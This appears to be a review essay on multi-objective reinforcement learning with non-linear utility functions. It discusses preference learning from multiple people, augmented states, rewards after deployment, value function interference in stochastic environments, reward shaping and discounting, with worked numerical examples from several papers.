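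These results are weaker evidence for non-linear utility than they first appear. The weighted sum did badly in Sokoban and Doors because it gave the two rewards equal weight. When the experimenters multiplied the impact reward by 100, the weighted sum scored 40 in Sokoban and 43 in Doors after training, and it matched the thresholded agent's original scores on both bottle tasks. When they cut the impact reward to a tenth without adjusting the threshold, the thresholded agent's score fell to −4 in Sokoban and 25 in Doors. Either rule could therefore produce safe behaviour or fail, depending on the numbers the designer chose. Smith and colleagues call the breakable-bottles task a toy problem, and its five-square corridor can't show how either rule would handle side effects that nobody has thought to measure.

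### Learning what people value

In all these experiments, researchers wrote both the objectives and the utility function. Real users may be unable to write either, so researchers are increasingly trying to learn them from human choices. Usually, people compare pairs of examples of behaviour, and a reward model learns to score the preferred examples higher. Developers of language models popularised this method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and typically pool everyone's answers to train one reward model.

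Pooling people's preferences can hide disagreement. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer a brief answer and the other half a detailed one. In the standard statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Equal rewards fit an even split best, so the reward model treats strong but opposite preferences as indifference.

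*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate reward model for each person, or "teacher", and trains six policies that give the teachers different weights. The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm. In the main tests, two scripted teachers with conflicting aims, such as speed and saving energy, each answered 3,900 questions. One measure was hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. On one of the running robots, LEMUR reached 3.67 million, against 2.27 million for a rival that also learned six policies but pooled the teachers' answers. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

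LEMUR also gave both teachers better results than agents trained on an average of the learned rewards or on a single pooled reward model. But the evaluation used each teacher's favourite policy from the set, so LEMUR could offer each teacher a different policy, while the single-policy agents had to satisfy both at once. This comparison is fair if each person can have their own agent, but less informative if two people have to share one.

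Adikari and colleagues also tried the method with human teachers, all members of the research team. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and the resulting set included a gait that balanced their preferences for fast and calm movement. The main experiments combine the teachers' rewards only as weighted sums, but the paper reports that the method is also compatible with non-linear combinations.

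In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to represent groups of people. They note that some researchers personalise language models with user embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each user, and they aim for a method that is easier to interpret. People say which of two behaviours they prefer overall and which better serves each of several named values. The algorithm then learns one shared reward for each value, sorts people into groups with similar priorities, and trains a policy for each group. It assumes that people largely agree on what a value means but differ in how much it matters to them.

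One measure of success is how often a group's priorities reproduce its members' choices, averaged over everyone, which can hide a badly served minority. If the model gets every choice right for 19 people and every choice wrong for the twentieth, it still scores 0.95. The method also assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the values, so it could not learn that someone insists on a minimum level of safety before anything else counts. Vamplew, a co-author, has himself argued since 2018 that weighted sums are too limited for alignment.

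A person may also be unable to say which of two options is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" as a possible answer and uses it to infer several objectives. Suppose one car journey is 4 points better than another on both speed and safety. With one simple choice of the model's parameters, the probability that a person prefers it is about 94%. If it is 4 points better on speed but 4 points worse on safety, the probability that the person answers "incomparable" is about 98%. With the two objectives weighted equally, the usual model would give each journey in the second pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

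Inferring several objectives makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex error function, so a learning algorithm can settle on an answer that isn't the best. Their method also requires the number of objectives in advance. It infers objectives that may conflict, but a user would still need a utility function, linear or not, to choose between them.

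### Can users tell the policies apart?

Even if an agent has learned the right objectives, users choosing between its policies may not see everything that matters. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) points out that software usually describes each policy only by its expected return on each objective. In the paper's example, a submarine looks for treasure while trying to save time. Two policies can have very similar returns even though one always goes left and the other always goes right. If the waters on the right are more dangerous and the rewards don't record this, a user who compares only the returns will miss the difference. Similarly, two mining plans could have identical yields even though one involves digging under a village.

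Mone and colleagues propose a way to find such cases. They record 50 runs of each policy, use a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers that summarises the behaviour, and average the lists for each policy. They then flag for inspection any pairs of policies with similar returns but very different behaviour. They demonstrate the method on grid worlds and simulated robots whose policies came from weighted sums. The method can show that two policies behave differently, but the user has to decide whether the difference matters.

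## What does a non-linear utility function demand in training and in use?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate called a Q-value for every state-action pair and updates it using the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to every remaining option.

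With a non-linear utility function, past rewards matter. Suppose u is the smaller of two totals, and an agent receives (4,0) and then (0,4). Each reward alone has a utility of 0, but the total is (4,4), which has a utility of 4. Vamplew and colleagues therefore acknowledge in the 2024 proposal that methods based on the Bellman equation may need an augmented state, which combines the environment's state with the rewards received so far in the episode.

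*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) uses a two-step example to show how much this memory can raise utility. The first step gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that gives (4,0) and one that gives (0,4). Utility is again the smaller of the two totals, and the user judges by ESR, which applies u to each episode. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the opposite one, so it always ends with (4,4) and scores 4. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time, ends those episodes with (8,0) or (0,8), and scores 2 on average.

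The agent doesn't need this memory if it always arrives in a given state with the same total, for example because nothing in the environment is random or because all rewards come at the end. In other cases, the running total may not be enough. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent must also know how many steps have passed, because discounting shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent with a total of (3,0) can finish with a final reward of either (0,4) or (1,3.5). After one step, (1,3.5) gives the higher utility, 3.15 compared with 3. After two steps, (0,4) does, with 3 compared with about 2.84.

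### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent in an unchanging environment no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs them, because it has to keep its running total up to date. This is no problem in a video game, where the program can keep calculating rewards. But when engineers train a robot to fold clothes or open doors, they may measure its success with thermal cameras, motion-capture systems or accelerometers. With a non-linear u, they might have to leave this equipment in place after training. If it failed, the robot could no longer follow its policy properly, even if it could still see its surroundings.

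One solution is a reward model, which learns to predict rewards from the transitions recorded during training. This is easier than learning from human preferences because developers can train the model on the true rewards. But a reward model can average over random outcomes that the agent needs to tell apart. In a longer version of the two-step example, the agent can avoid the initial gamble and take a safe route that always gives (3,3). If it sees the true rewards, it should gamble, because it can then choose the right second action and score 4. A reward model would predict (2,2), the average of the gamble's two outcomes, whichever one had occurred, so the agent couldn't tell which second action was right.

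If developers train the agent with true rewards and switch to the reward model at deployment, the agent still gambles but can't tell which reward it is missing, so it scores 2. If they train it with the reward model from the start, it learns to take the safe route and scores 3. Developers therefore need to know before training which rewards the agent can observe in deployment. Vamplew and Foale did not run experiments, so it is unclear how well reward models would work on real robots.

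### Learning when outcomes are random

An augmented state records only the current episode, but SER, which applies u to average returns, also depends on other episodes. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that agents that learn action values may therefore miss the best policy under SER, and may even settle on one that is worse on some objectives and better on none.

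*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) investigated the problem with a small game called Space Traders. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) used the same game to test possible solutions. The agent carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can fly directly, take a slower but safer indirect route, or teleport, which is quick but risky. The user wants the shortest average time that still allows at least 88% of missions to succeed.

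The best policy is to fly direct on the way out, which fails 10% of the time, and take the indirect route home. But once the agent reaches planet B, it ignores the missions that failed on the way there. The direct route home then meets the 88% success target and is faster, so the agent always takes it. Flying direct both ways would fail too often, so the agent takes the indirect route out. This policy meets the target but takes longer than the best one.

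Standard multi-objective Q-learning found the best policy in only one of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how strongly new experience changes the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the slower policy. They then tried three repairs, again with a falling learning rate:

- Subtracting a point for each failed mission led to the best policy in all 20 runs, but the agent went back to the slower policy when the researchers added one more stop to the journey.
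- Giving the agent statistics about other episodes also worked in all 20 runs, but failed when the researchers swapped the travel times of the two legs.
- Making the agent commit to a complete policy at the start of each episode worked in all but one run across every version of the game.

Committing to a complete policy is impractical in larger environments. Space Traders has two states with three actions each, so it has nine deterministic policies. With ten such states, it would have 59,049.

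With a threshold, small errors in the estimates can also change which policy looks best. In one of the 2024 tests by Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, a simulated submarine had to find as much treasure as possible in at most 13 time steps. One policy found 18.5 units but took 14 steps. When the researchers added 2.5 to every estimate, this policy appeared to meet the limit and rose from eighth place to first. A weighted sum would have kept the ranking the same, because every policy's score would have risen by the same amount. In Space Traders, a few lucky missions sometimes made flying direct both ways look like the best policy.

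### When averages hide the best action

Under ESR, the main difficulty is that Q-values are averages. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call the resulting problem value function interference. In their example with three objectives, utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. A variable action gives (7,−1,−5) or (7,−5,−1) with equal chance, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. A steady action always gives (8,−3,−3), which has a utility of 7. The variable action is better under ESR, but its Q-value is the average outcome, (7,−3,−3), which has a utility of only 5, so the agent chooses the steady action.

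The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of settings. With a learning rate of 0.7 or lower, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong choice. An augmented state does not help here, because the missing information is about the future.

Interference can also occur when nothing in the environment is random. If two later actions have equal utility but different rewards, an agent that picks between them at random will average their rewards when it evaluates earlier actions. Breaking ties the same way every time reduced the share of trials with wrong results by almost 30 percentage points, but many wrong results remained. The researchers think these occurred because the action the agent rated best kept changing while it was learning.

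### Newer methods

An agent can avoid interference by learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. In the example above, the agent would then know both outcomes of the variable action and could correctly calculate that action's utility as 9. Vamplew and colleagues recommend this approach but do not test it.

Another option is to learn utility directly. The method in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generates various non-linear utility functions and optimises policies for them. According to Vamplew and colleagues, the method applies u to the running total at each step and gives an ordinary algorithm scalar rewards based on the result, much like the construction Bowling and colleagues describe. This prevents interference and may reduce the effect of overestimation. But the agent no longer predicts each objective separately,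 which makes its decisions harder to explain and removes the vector estimates that several policies could share.

Policy-search methods adjust the policy as a whole, so they avoid the step-by-step comparisons that mislead Q-learning in Space Traders. In *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) say that earlier policy-search methods learn inefficiently, give highly variable results and often end with poor policies. Their method predicts expected utility directly, and they report that it outperformed other multi-objective policy-search methods that learn only from the current policy's experience. But policy search still needs an augmented state, so the agent still needs rewards after deployment.

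Some researchers avoid choosing a utility function during training. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared Pareto Q-learning, which keeps every undominated option, with Q-learning that used weighted sums or a non-linear utility function. The agents with utility functions often lost good solutions they had already found. On a submarine task, Pareto Q-learning reached a similar overall score much faster. However, it needs a lot of memory in larger environments.

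These difficulties make conditioned networks harder to adapt to non-linear utility than the 2024 proposal suggests. For SER, the obvious adaptation is to give the network an augmented state and the parameters of u, which Ding and colleagues expect to fail in random environments. The proposal's mining example needs ESR, where a network that predicts average returns would be vulnerable to interference.

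### When there is no best policy

A best policy may not exist for every utility function. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) studied which utility functions guarantee one under SER. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) extended the analysis to ESR.

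Suppose two actions give rewards of (1,0) and (0,1), and the utility of an average result (x,y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is greater than 0. Under SER, an agent that takes the (1,0) action with probability p > 0 has a utility of 2 − p/2. It can always do better by making p smaller, but if p is 0 it loses the bonus and its utility drops to 1.

Under ESR, an agent may have a reason to procrastinate. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between the rewards (1,0) and (0,1000), and it needs some of each to get a positive utility. With γ = 0.1, its utility is about 112 if it takes (1,0) on the first step, 1,011 if it waits until the second and 1,101 if it waits until the third. It always gains by waiting longer, but its utility is negative if it waits forever. If the small reward stood for a safety check, the agent would always have a reason to postpone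 the check.

Both of these utility functions have a sudden jump. Rodriguez-Soto proves that under SER, if u is continuous and the environment is finite, there is a best policy from any given starting state. A jump can be harmless, as when the mining company's utility jumps at 60 units, because delivering exactly 60 fulfils the contract and the agent does not have to approach a limit it can never reach.

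For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto argues that if u is continuous, some optimal policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. The argument relies on an unproved assumption about the returns such policies can produce. It conflicts with a two-step example from Vamplew and Foale, in which u is continuous and the environment is finite, but memoryless policies score at most 2 while a policy with memory scores 4.

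A policy that is best from the start may also look wrong later. Suppose u is the sum of the squares of two reward totals, and the agent first receives (1,0) and then chooses between (0,6) and (4,4). Over both steps, (4,4) is the better choice, with a utility of 41 compared with 37. But if the agent counts only the second reward, (0,6) looks better, at 36 compared with 32. An agent with an augmented state still counts the first reward, so it would stick to its original plan.

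### Shaping and discounting

Developers often speed up learning with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for progress towards a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they can design these rewards to change every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With a non-linear u, even a constant change can alter how the policies rank. Suppose an agent with a target of 6 can get a return of 5 or 8. It should choose 5, which is closer. If shaping subtracts 2 from both returns, they become 3 and 6, and the agent chooses the option whose true return is 8. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective so that the agent can still work out its true utility.

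Vamplew and colleagues also propose treating the discount factor γ, which determined the choice of nugget in the gold example, as part of the user's utility. Developers normally fix γ before training and have to train another agent to see the effect of a different value. Under the proposal, the agent would instead learn policies for many values of γ, and the user would choose how patient it should be.

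According to a footnote in the paper, discounting transforms the reward at each step, whereas SER and ESR transform a total. For any one value of γ, the return is still a sum of discounted rewards, so the Bellman equation holds and the agent does not need to remember past rewards. This makes discounting easier to handle than the proposal's other applications.

### Several timescales at once

The per-step criterion of Mertens and colleagues also transforms each reward before adding, but it allows the transformation to be non-linear:

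Per-step: E[ u(**r**₀) + γu(**r**₁) + γ²u(**r**₂) + … ]

In their toxic-exposure simulation, three workers share three tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose depends on the task's toxicity and the worker's skill, with some random variation. Leaving out that variation, the doses are:

| Worker | Most toxic task | Middle task | Least toxic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most experienced) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
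| 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 (least experienced) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility functions penalise doses above roughly 25 a day or 400 a month. If worker 1 does the most toxic task every day, each daily dose is acceptable, but the monthly total of about 525 is too high.

Under ESR, the trained agent rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit, although they sometimes exceeded the daily one. Under SER, it protected workers 1 and 2 by often giving worker 3 the most toxic task. A combined method, which multiplied the daily, monthly and long-term utilities, gave worker 3 that task even more often. The paper describes the per-step agent inconsistently, first as avoiding switches between tasks and later as switching.

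Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection, and that looking at only one timescale could hide this. But each criterion used a different learning algorithm, so the criteria may not explain all the differences between the schedules. In the monthly utility function, each worker contributes nearly 1 at a low dose, 0.5 at 400 and almost 0 at a very high dose. If all three workers receive 400, the total is 1.5. If worker 3 always does the most toxic task and worker 2 the least toxic one, the total is almost 2. ESR should therefore favour sacrificing worker 3 too, which suggests that the agent reached its fairer schedule because its algorithm missed a higher-scoring one. If the designers had used the utility of the worst-off worker instead of the sum, the balanced schedule would have scored 0.5 and the unequal one almost 0.
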